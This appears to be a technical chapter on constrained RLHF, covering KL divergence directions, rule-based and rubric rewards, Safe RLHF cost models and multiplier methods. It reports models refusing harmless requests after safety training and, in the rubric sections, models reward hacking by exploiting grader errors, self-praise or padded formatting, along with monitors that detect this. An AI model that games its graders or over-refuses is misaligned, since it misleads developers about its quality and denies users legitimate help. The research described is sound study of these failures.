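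Solving for the multiplier sets the rate in the ideal distribution, but the trained model can still miss that rate. The trained model wrote about women in 36.7% of its biographies. Part of the shortfall may come from the search for the multiplier, which stopped once the squared error was below 0.01, so the weighted share could have been as low as 40%. The rest arose when the model was trained to imitate the ideal distribution. Large increases were the hardest to achieve. When the researchers set targets for four professions at once, science rose from 1.5% to 20.1% against a target of 40%, while sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to its target of 10%.

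Khalifa and colleagues also compared their method with reinforcement learning on 17 requirements that every text had to meet, such as containing a certain word. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty satisfied the requirements slightly more often, but its texts were less varied. In one test, each text had to be rated very positive by a classifier. In 10,000 samples, the model trained by reinforcement learning produced 4,418 copies of one sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, and 3,560 copies of another.

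### Imitating the target or climbing towards it

Korbak and colleagues explain how the two kinds of training are related. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal solution and $Z$ its rescaling factor, then for any model $\pi$

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Raising it therefore brings the model closer to $\pi^*$, as measured by the reverse KL, which puts the model first in the divergence. A model that imitates samples from its target, as in posterior regularization and the work on biographies, instead minimizes the forward KL, which puts the target first.

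The direction matters only when the model falls short of its target. Suppose the target for the dose model is 49% answers that say to check with a pharmacist, 49% that say to read the leaflet and 2% without a caution. Suppose also that the model can reach only one of two distributions:

| Reachable distribution | Pharmacist | Leaflet | No caution | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
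| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Broad | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Minimizing the forward KL would select the broad distribution, because the narrow one almost never mentions the leaflet. Minimizing the reverse KL would select the narrow one, because the broad one often produces answers that the target nearly rules out. The reverse KL tends to let through fewer unwanted outputs than the forward KL, but it also tends to preserve less variety.

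Both the forward and reverse KL can be used with scores from any source. A developer can imitate a target built from human preferences by sampling replies from the reference model, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$ and fine-tuning on them. Fan proves that this minimizes the forward KL to the same ideal solution that RLHF approaches by minimizing the reverse KL.

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) compared the two directions of the KL divergence on thirteen tasks, mostly with GPT-2, changing the divergence but keeping the target the same. The reverse KL generally satisfied the requirements best but gave less varied text, while the forward KL gave more varied text but satisfied the requirements less well. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, balanced these aims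 well. The differences persisted in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

When training required a particular word, the forward KL also gave the worst results of the divergences tested, even when the forward KL was the measure. Go and colleagues attribute this to noise, since a few texts that are far more probable under the target than under the model can dominate an update. When they used targets that the model could represent exactly, training with the reverse KL lost variety at first but then recovered it, while training with the forward KL still lagged. Some of the difference between the two directions therefore comes from the model's limited capacity and some from the difficulty of training.

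Korbak and colleagues reduced the noise in the updates with a technique from reinforcement learning. They subtracted a baseline, the average weight, from the weight of each text, which leaves the expected update unchanged. When the requirement was to include the word "amazing" and each update used 256 texts, the model trained with the baseline met it half the time after a million samples, while the model trained without the baseline never did.

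### From biographies to proofs

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) later applied the same approach to mathematics in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Their target was the original model's distribution with all incorrect proofs removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. They used a family of divergences that runs from the forward KL to the reverse KL.

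Kruszewski and colleagues found that with 256 attempts per theorem, a setting near the forward KL had the highest success rate of any method they tested. Settings very close to the reverse KL matched reinforcement learning on single attempts. Standard reinforcement learning without a KL penalty beat the original model on single attempts but lost its lead by 16 attempts, because it kept producing similar proofs. On one problem it wrote the same proof 16 times. They tested only Lean proofs and one starting model. They warn that more variety comes with weaker adherence, which could be more worrying when the aim is to control behaviour. A failed proof does little harm if a checker rejects it, but an answer that lacks a needed caution still reaches the person who asked.

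They blame the loss of variety on the divergence rather than on the target. Dymetman illustrates this with a small example of five possible outputs, three of them valid. The ideal solution gives the valid ones probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One imperfect model keeps these proportions but produces invalid outputs 7% of the time. Another produces invalid outputs only 2% of the time but gives one valid output 88% of the probability. When $\beta$ is below about 0.06, the reinforcement-learning objective ranks the repetitive model higher.

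A developer can't fix this just by increasing the penalty for leaving the reference model. In *ARMOR* (2026), a larger $\beta$ sharply reduced the reverse KL between the trained model and the reference model, but the forward KL fell much more slowly, a sign that the model was still neglecting some kinds of reply. Changing the direction of the penalty isn't a reliable fix either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results in mathematics with the reverse KL than with the forward KL, probably because the forward KL kept the model's answers too random. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared its proposed method with penalties in both directions, and with one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in a small simulated problem. The other penalties lost correctness or moved further from the original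 mix of correct answers than the proposed method did.

### Whether constraints generalize better by nature

There is no mathematical reason to expect a written constraint to carry over better to new situations than preference data just because the constraint states a principle and the data only record choices. Suppose a reward model had learned to give −1 to every answer without a caution and 0 to every other answer, just like the written score. If the developer used the same starting model, questions, $\beta$, algorithm and random seed, the two training runs would produce identical parameters, so the resulting models would behave identically on every new question. Training on the written score does not store a separate copy of the rule in the model.

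Any advantage of one method over the other has to come from a difference between the two runs, such as the scoring function or the training questions. A written check for cautions may still work on medicines that labellers never saw, where a reward model has to extrapolate. But a search for English keywords would fail on replies in French, which a reward model built on a multilingual language model might score correctly. Both methods can use training questions for which nobody has written a reply, because both can score new replies, but a reward model's scores may be less reliable on questions unlike those the labellers saw.

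Optimization is another source of differences. Fan compared the updates made by PPO and GRPO, another common reinforcement-learning algorithm, using the same reward. When the training replies stayed close to those of the reference model, the updates pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. When they were not kept close, the similarity fell to between 0.11 and 0.36. Updates from reward-weighted fine-tuning differed from GRPO's even when the replies stayed close, with similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Different updates need not lead to different results. In a separate test on 256 mathematics problems, a model trained by a reward-weighted method solved 106 and one trained with GRPO solved 97, a difference too small to show that either method was better.

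An experiment that compares a constraint with human feedback therefore provides little evidence about the two methods in general unless it keeps the training questions and the algorithm the same. The picture experiment by Hu and colleagues nearly did this, and the learned constraint performed far better than the fixed one. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the result is evidence against fixed constraints having an automatic advantage on familiar inputs, but it does not show how either version would handle unfamiliar ones.

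## Scoring replies against written rules during reinforcement learning

Keyword searches are unreliable at detecting cautions, but language models can usually recognize them. Developers can therefore write rules in ordinary language, have a model check each reply during reinforcement learning, and reward the replies that comply. This is called a rule-based reward, and the model or program that checks the replies is called the grader.

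Mu and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI developed for handling requests that might be unsafe. OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

### From a written policy to a reward

Mu and colleagues started from a policy that assigns each request one of three kinds of reply. The model should briefly refuse requests for criminal advice. If someone mentions self-harm, it should respond with sympathy but decline to describe methods. It should comply with harmless requests, even those on sensitive subjects, such as classifying a piece of hate speech.

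They then split the policy into 21 yes-or-no statements, called propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticizes the user". Language models answered these narrow questions more accurately than they rated replies against the whole policy. The same proposition can count for or against a reply, depending on the request. For example, a reply about self-harm has to encourage the user to seek professional help, but a refusal of criminal advice should not.

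For each proposition, the grader reads a description and the reply, and answers yes or no. The probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$ of the reply. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions.

Next, written rules sort the combinations of propositions into five classes, from an ideal reply to one with forbidden content. A refusal with an apology is ideal, but it ranks lower if it also lectures the user. Multiplying the grader's probabilities gives a probability for each class, and these five numbers serve as further features.

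The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features to the score from an ordinary reward model, which had learned only from comparisons of helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The researchers generated the comparisons for fitting the weights. For each of about 6,700 conversations, a language model wrote four replies to order. If the request called for a refusal, it wrote a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and a reply with the forbidden content. The policy already determined their ranking, so nobody had to judge them. If $y_w$ is the better of two replies and $y_l$ the worse, the fitting procedure minimizes

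$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_l) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_w)\big)\big]$$

This loss reaches zero once every better reply scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Each kind of reply has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 conversations per kind were enough for a low error rate.

### The weighted sum as a set of soft constraints

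With the usual KL penalty, the ideal result of training on the total reward is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R_{\text{rm}}(x,y)/\beta} \;\times\; e^{\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

The part before the multiplication sign is the model that training on the reward model alone would produce. The part after it is the factor that projection uses to enforce several expectation constraints at once, with multipliers $\lambda_i = -w_i/\beta$. A negative weight lowers a feature's average, as an upper limit does, and a positive weight raises it. The constraints are soft because the weights are finite. A reply that breaks a rule loses some reward, but its total can still be higher than that of a reply that follows the rule if the reward model scores it high enough.

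Unlike an expectation constraint, the weighted sum has no limit $b$. Mu and colleagues fit the weights to get the ranking right, which doesn't guarantee any particular rate. In the dose example, the labellers' comparisons already put the three kinds of reply 1.10 apart. If the policy ranks them in the same order, the ranking will be right even if a rule about cautions has zero weight. But training with $\beta = 1$ would leave out the caution in 20.7% of replies.

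The developer would have to solve for the weight that gives 10%, which is about −0.85. The model would then give 88% cautious answers, 10% answers without a caution and 2% refusals, whereas reaching the same limit by lowering $\beta$ cut refusals to 0.3%.

### Fewer refusals of harmless requests

Mu and colleagues compared three ways of training a model about the size of GPT-4. Members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. They counted 283 harmless requests and 70 that called for a refusal.

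| Training | Replies free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety comparisons added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human safety comparisons produced nothing unsafe, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests, including one to explain how to steal a base in baseball. The model trained with rule-based rewards refused only 3% but gave some unsafe replies. Its lead of 1.3 points over the helpfulness-only model is small relative to the standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. A larger test, using 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, separated those two models more clearly. Llama Guard 2, an independent safety classifier, passed 85.7% of replies from the helpfulness-only model, 95.2% from the model with rule-based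 rewards, and 98.8% from the model trained on human safety comparisons.

The human-feedback model's caution came partly from how the researchers collected the data. Their first version refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the safety data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data was enough to cause this even though it made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers added bad refusals by hand and trained again, and the table shows the corrected model. A better-balanced dataset might have narrowed the gap further, so the result doesn't show that human comparisons inevitably make a model overcautious. It still illustrates an advantage of rules, which penalize any unnecessary refusal the model produces, even if the data contains no example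 of it.

The rules also needed less human labelling. In automated tests on smaller models, the combined score was 94.1 with rule-based rewards and 85.7 with the full set of human safety data. The latter score fell to 81.5 when the researchers cut the human data to 518 replies, the number they had labelled for the grader. Adding the rules to the overcautious human-feedback reward model also helped, reducing refusals of harmless requests by 16 percentage points.

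### How good the grader has to be

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on the hand-labelled replies. Average accuracy rose with size, from 44%, which is worse than a coin toss, to 68%, 75% and 94%. The largest grader recognized threatening language 99.6% of the time, but correctly judged whether a reply fully complied with the request only 83% of the time.

Training with a smaller grader made the model refuse more harmless requests, but its safety stayed about the same across the four grader sizes. Errors in the total reward fit this pattern. With the smallest grader, the total reward was higher for a flawed reply than for the ideal one in 33% of comparisons for harmless requests, but in only 5% for requests that called for a brief refusal. With the largest grader, the figures were 1.5% and 0.3%.

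Changing the ratio of harmful to harmless requests in training also traded safety against helpfulness. Setting the weights by hand instead of fitting them generally led to more unnecessary refusals, and so did dropping the learned reward model's score on the safety conversations. A developer who writes good rules still has to choose the mix of training requests, and that choice affects behaviour in ways that aren't visible in the rules.

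### Where the rules come from

Rules can be detailed policies, like OpenAI's, or general principles, as in Constitutional AI, an earlier method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In that method, a model used the principles to revise replies and to judge which of two replies was better, and its judgements were used to train a reward model. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model. They also warn that details of the rules can get lost when developers first turn them into comparisons. For the dose model, a detailed policy would let the developer, rather than the grader, decide whether a missing caution matters, but the developer would have to write and maintain that policy.

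A developer can also extract rules from preference data. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 pairs of replies and asked it to explain why one was better. The model then turned its reasoning into rules and merged the duplicates, which left 1% to 2% of the original number. For the main dataset, 256 comparisons were enough. During training, a smaller model checked each reply against every rule, and the share of rules satisfied was added to the learned reward. One extracted rule was to recommend professional consultation when relevant, which is close to the caution the dose model needs. A developer could also read the rules before training and delete a bad one, such as a rule to give everyone an American hotline number.

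The trained model had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 16.8% for the best version without rules. The rules may not account for the whole gain, because Wang and Xiong had also told the grader to pass only concise replies and had rescaled the rule-based reward. Two variants without one or both of these changes reached only 14.5% and 16.5%. The grader was also somewhat inconsistent. When the researchers asked it the same question 100 times with random sampling, it gave its more common answer about 84% of the time.

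Some requirements can be checked without a language model. *Aligning to Constraints for Data-Efficient Language Model Customization* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) presents ACT, a method that applies the old idea of constraint-driven learning to a language model. In one task, the model had to assign types to the people, places and things in a sentence. A short Python function checked that every type came from a list of 112 and that anything labelled "artist" was also labelled "person". ACT sampled several replies to each of 1,000 unlabelled sentences and trained the model to prefer those that passed. The model did nearly as well as one trained on human labels for the same number of sentences. ACT trains on rankings rather than using reinforcement learning, but the function could also supply a reward.

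Scoring replies with code is reliable when the rule fits the task closely. For questions about the order of events, ACT could check only that the model never placed one event both before and after another. This check raised one accuracy measure by 2.4 points, less than additional labelled examples did, because many wrong answers are consistent with each other. For summaries, no simple program could check whether the text was relevant, so ACT used a similarity score from a trained model. The relevance of a caution about medicines is similarly hard to check with a simple program.

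### A checklist for every question

Since 2025, researchers have extended rule-based rewards from safety to open-ended questions in medicine and science. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate checklist, or rubric, for every training question, based on a reference answer. One way to compute the reward is to add up the weights of the items that a reply satisfies and divide by the total weight:

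$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the grader decides that the reply satisfies item $j$, and 0 otherwise. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall items, which are about avoiding a specific mistake, have a weight of 0.9.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven items with a total weight of 5.3. A reply that applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's data, interprets the test result and then recommends all 780 at once satisfies one essential, one important and one optional item, for a reward of 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. A terse reply that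 recommends 150 and explains nothing satisfies the essential item on the dose and at most the pitfall item, for a reward of at most 0.36. The reply with about five times the recommended dose scores slightly higher because a weighted sum lets good features compensate for a dangerous one, just as an average lets safe replies compensate for unsafe ones.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but it doesn't show how much each item contributed. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on the same grader's overall impression without a rubric. Rubrics written by people did about as well as the generated ones, at 34.8%, while rubrics generated without a reference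 answer led to a score of 32.0%. Using one list of generic criteria for all questions also did worse than using a separate rubric for each one.

GPT-4o-mini graded the replies both in training and in these tests, so part of the gain could come from learning to produce what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The relative improvement of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is harder to explain that way. Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which combining checkable answers with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

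### Grader errors that grow with training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific rubrics with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They also had three leading models from different companies judge the same replies on the same rubrics. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

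With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the items for which the model had just started getting credit. In medicine, the share of these items that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. As with learned reward models, a grader's accuracy on ordinary replies was a poor guide to its accuracy later in training.

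The mistakes followed a few patterns. Graders gave full credit when a reply met only part of a requirement, treated something unstated as if the reply had said it, or accepted a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, but each kind made up nearly the same share of the total. In the dose example, a grader might accept "pharmacists can advise on many medicines" as a caution about this dose. A developer who spot-checks only failed replies would never see such a case, so the spot checks have to include replies the grader passed.

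Running a panel of strong models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no other grader. They have the model write replies with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those replies become when the rubric is hidden. The gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward gave no sign of this change and was still at or near its highest point at the end.

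### Replies written to please the grader

A grader can also have biases unrelated to the rules. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created such biases under controlled conditions in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever a reply contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise, certain words, a blessing or a particular format. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the model began to exploit the bonus.

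The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On medical questions, it started using blessings after 68 steps but self-praise only after 460. Features that already tended to accompany good replies spread sooner, because the ordinary reward reinforced them too. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1% on HealthBench, compared with 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training without the bonus.

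In a real training run, the developer has no separate score that excludes the bonus, and a single self-praising reply may look normal. Comparing early replies with late ones reveals the pattern. The researchers built an AI agent that made this comparison using only the replies, rubrics and total rewards. Across the six runs, it dated the start of the exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the exploitation in three of them. Each run had only one planted preference, but a real grader may have several that are harder to separate.

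*Rubric Dropout* found a similar drift without planting anything. Late in training, replies consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions every reply reached the length limit. The paper's remedy leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's items at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. For the largest model tested, omitting about half the items raised the average late-training score from a stronger judge from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The best scores during training hardly changed. Dropping items mostly slowed the decline, and the science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy.

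### Qualities that no rule mentions

Even a perfect grader would reward only what the rules cover. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel compared the original model with the medical model trained using the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

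One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. As training went on, replies became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. Still, the dose model could change in the same way, adding a caution to every reply along with details about interactions, side effects and storage, some of them wrong.

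Neither the training reward nor a stronger grader with the same rubric would reveal this problem. A developer would have to track things outside the rubric, such as reply length and the number of false claims, and ask some judges to compare replies without seeing the rules.

Rules against mistakes are hard to write because the mistakes are hard to foresee. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all the pitfall items from their generated rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that a language model writing a rubric can't anticipate which errors the trained model will make. Mu and colleagues instead kept the learned reward model in the total reward to cover qualities that are hard to state as rules, such as the overall coherence of an essay. This brings back the reward model's errors, so the developer has to watch for errors from both the rules and the reward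 model.

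## Putting a ceiling on a learned measure of harm

With rule-based rewards, people write down what makes a reply bad. Developers can instead set a limit on harm and train a model on human feedback to measure it. This suits harms that labellers can recognize but nobody can define well enough for a rule.

### Separate labels for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organized answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. A labeller who has to choose the better response must weigh helpfulness against harm, and different labellers will weigh them differently.

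The researchers therefore had 70 crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and self-harm, and marked it safe or unsafe. Then they ranked the replies to each prompt once for each quality. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The labelling scheme came from *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset by several of the same researchers.

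The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which gives more harmful replies higher numbers. If $y_a$ is the more harmful reply in a pair and $y_b$ the less harmful, the cost model's loss is

$$L(c) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(y_a)-c(y_b)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_a c(y_a)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_b c(y_b)\big)\big]$$

where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual loss for comparisons, which determines only the differences between costs. The other two push unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below it. In the first round of training, the cost model classified 95.6% of test replies correctly as safe or unsafe. In the next two rounds, new cost models managed about 85%.

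### A limit on the average and a moving multiplier

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they settled for an expectation constraint on the learned cost:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le b$$

They also kept the usual KL penalty. Training alternates between two updates. The language model takes a step that raises $r - \lambda c$, and then the program adjusts the multiplier:

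$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - b\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The constant $\alpha$ sets the speed.

The limit $b$ was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. These numbers have meaning only within the cost model and don't correspond to any particular rate of harmful replies. Suppose a cost model assigns −2 to the dose model's cautious answers, +2 to its answers without a caution and −4 to its refusals. The average cost before training is −0.6, so the model meets a limit of zero while leaving out the caution 40% of the time. With the preference scores from earlier and $\beta = 1$, the developer would have to lower the limit to about −1.66 to reduce that 40% to 10%, and would find the right limit only by counting how often answers include the caution.

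Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, for three rounds. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful replies. The share of replies that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.45%. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose, implying that people would find the final model more helpful than the original in about 89% of comparisons. The new data may account for much of these improvements.

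Another experiment compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is a little surprising, because in the ideal solution a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would produce the same model. Either the best weight was not among the seven, or changing the weight during training helped in a way the ideal solution doesn't capture.

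### The dose model with both ingredients

Now suppose the cost model has learned to give 1 to an answer without a caution and 0 to everything else, and the developer sets the limit at 0.1. The ideal solution has the same form as with rule-based rewards, with the learned cost in place of the written features:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\,e^{-\lambda c(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the labellers' preferences turn 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 into 0.5, 0.133 and 0.011 before rescaling. Meeting the limit then requires

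$$\frac{0.133\,e^{-\lambda}}{0.511 + 0.133\,e^{-\lambda}} = 0.1$$

so $\lambda \approx 0.85$, the same size of penalty as a written rule about cautions needed. The last row of the table shows the result:

| Training | With caution | Without caution | Refusal | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit alone | 0.750 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.226 |
| Comparisons alone, $\beta = 1$ | 0.776 | 0.207 | 0.017 | 0.174 |
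| Comparisons alone, $\beta = 0.56$ | 0.897 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.373 |
| Limit and comparisons, $\beta = 1$ | 0.880 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.328 |

Combining the limit with the comparisons lowers the multiplier needed from 1.79 to 0.85, because the comparisons have already halved the rate of missing cautions. The comparisons also determine what replaces the surplus answers, so cautious answers now outnumber refusals 45 to one instead of five to one. The developer didn't have to write a second constraint on refusals.

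The developer can also change $\beta$ and still keep the rate of missing cautions at 10%. With $\beta = 2$, the multiplier rises to 2.72 and refusals make up 5.6% of replies.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

Real training has to find $\lambda$ while the model is changing. Suppose the dose model's rate is 20.7% and $\lambda$ is close to zero. The multiplier starts to climb, but the model takes time to respond, and a program that tracks a moving average of the cost, as Safe RLHF does, reacts late. By the time the rate reaches 10%, $\lambda$ might be 1.5, which corresponds to a rate of 5.5%. The model therefore keeps adding cautions, and $\lambda$ falls, perhaps so far that the model starts omitting them again.

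Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the problem with a simplified case. With one number $x$ for the model and one number $y$ for the multiplier, each measured from its correct value, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha x_t$$

Each step multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by $1 + \alpha^2$, so the pair spirals outwards. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it is 64% further from the solution after 100 steps. In theory, the average over all the steps can still be close to the solution, but a developer releases the last model. The KL penalty dampens the spiral but doesn't guarantee that it stops.

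Their remedy adjusts the multiplier using a forecast of the excess over the limit, $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current excess and $g_{t-1}$ is the previous one. When the excess falls from 10 percentage points to 6, the forecast is 2, so the multiplier rises more slowly before the model reaches the limit. They prove that the last model approaches the solution at a steady rate if training can set every reply's probability freely. For a neural network, they prove only that it gets close, and how close depends on the errors in each update.

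They first tried this on a problem with two possible replies, one of them capped at 30%. Their method settled, while the standard method kept oscillating. On Alpaca-7B, their method met the safety limit and scored higher than the standard one on reward and safety. But they had chosen large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. These were about five times those of Dai and colleagues for the model and at least twelve times for the multiplier, so the gain at ordinary settings could be much smaller.

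### Solving for the multiplier in advance

The oscillation disappears if the developer calculates $\lambda$ before training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, do this by sampling replies from the reference model, scoring them for reward and cost, and minimizing

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{\left(r + \lambda(b - c)\right)/\beta}\right]$$

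This is the dual from projection with its sign reversed and a reward added. For the dose model, its slope at $\lambda = 0$ is $0.1 - 0.207 = -0.107$, and it reaches its minimum at $\lambda = 0.85$. The developer then trains the model once, with the fixed score $r - \lambda c$, and can reuse the scored samples for other limits.

Huang and colleagues sampled 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and trained Alpaca-7B with eight different multipliers. They predicted how much each would improve the average safety score:

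| $\lambda$ | Predicted improvement | Measured improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fell inside the interval, and in the other two (0.50 and 0.90) the model was safer than predicted. Each run took about 15 hours on a single graphics processor. With fewer than about 100 replies per prompt, the method tended to choose too large a multiplier. The same cost model supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so the experiment shows that the calculation works but doesn't test whether the cost model is right.

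A multiplier that is correct for the ideal distribution may be wrong for a network that can't represent that distribution. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) repeatedly train the model, measure how far it is from the limit and adjust the multiplier. They prove that this comes close to the best constrained model, with an error that depends on how well the network can approximate an arbitrary distribution. The method takes several training runs instead of one.

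*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) bounds how far harm can exceed the ceiling when a program searches for the multiplier in small steps. After $T$ steps, the excess is at most the error in the learned score plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/(T+1)$. Running more steps therefore reduces only the second term. The proof assumes that the program can calculate averages over all replies exactly, which is realistic for a short list of candidates but not for free-form text.

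### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the search for the right multiplier. They fix $\lambda$ and apply it only to the excess:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - b\big)$$

This is the penalty on slack from posterior regularization, with a learned cost as the feature. As in that method, any penalty above the required multiplier (here 0.85) gives a rate of exactly 10%, whereas a fixed weight of 5 on the whole cost would push the rate down to 0.2%. The developer can therefore safely set the penalty too high. In practice the rate may still jitter around the limit, where the penalty switches on and off, but there is no multiplier to accumulate error.

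Pandit and colleagues prove that the overshoot is at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least the largest possible reward divided by $\varepsilon$. If rewards are at most 2.2 in size, a $\lambda$ of 220 keeps the overshoot to at most one percentage point. In their experiments they used a moderate value found by trial, so the theorem doesn't certify the models they trained. They also say that the method enforces safety only in expectation, not for each reply.

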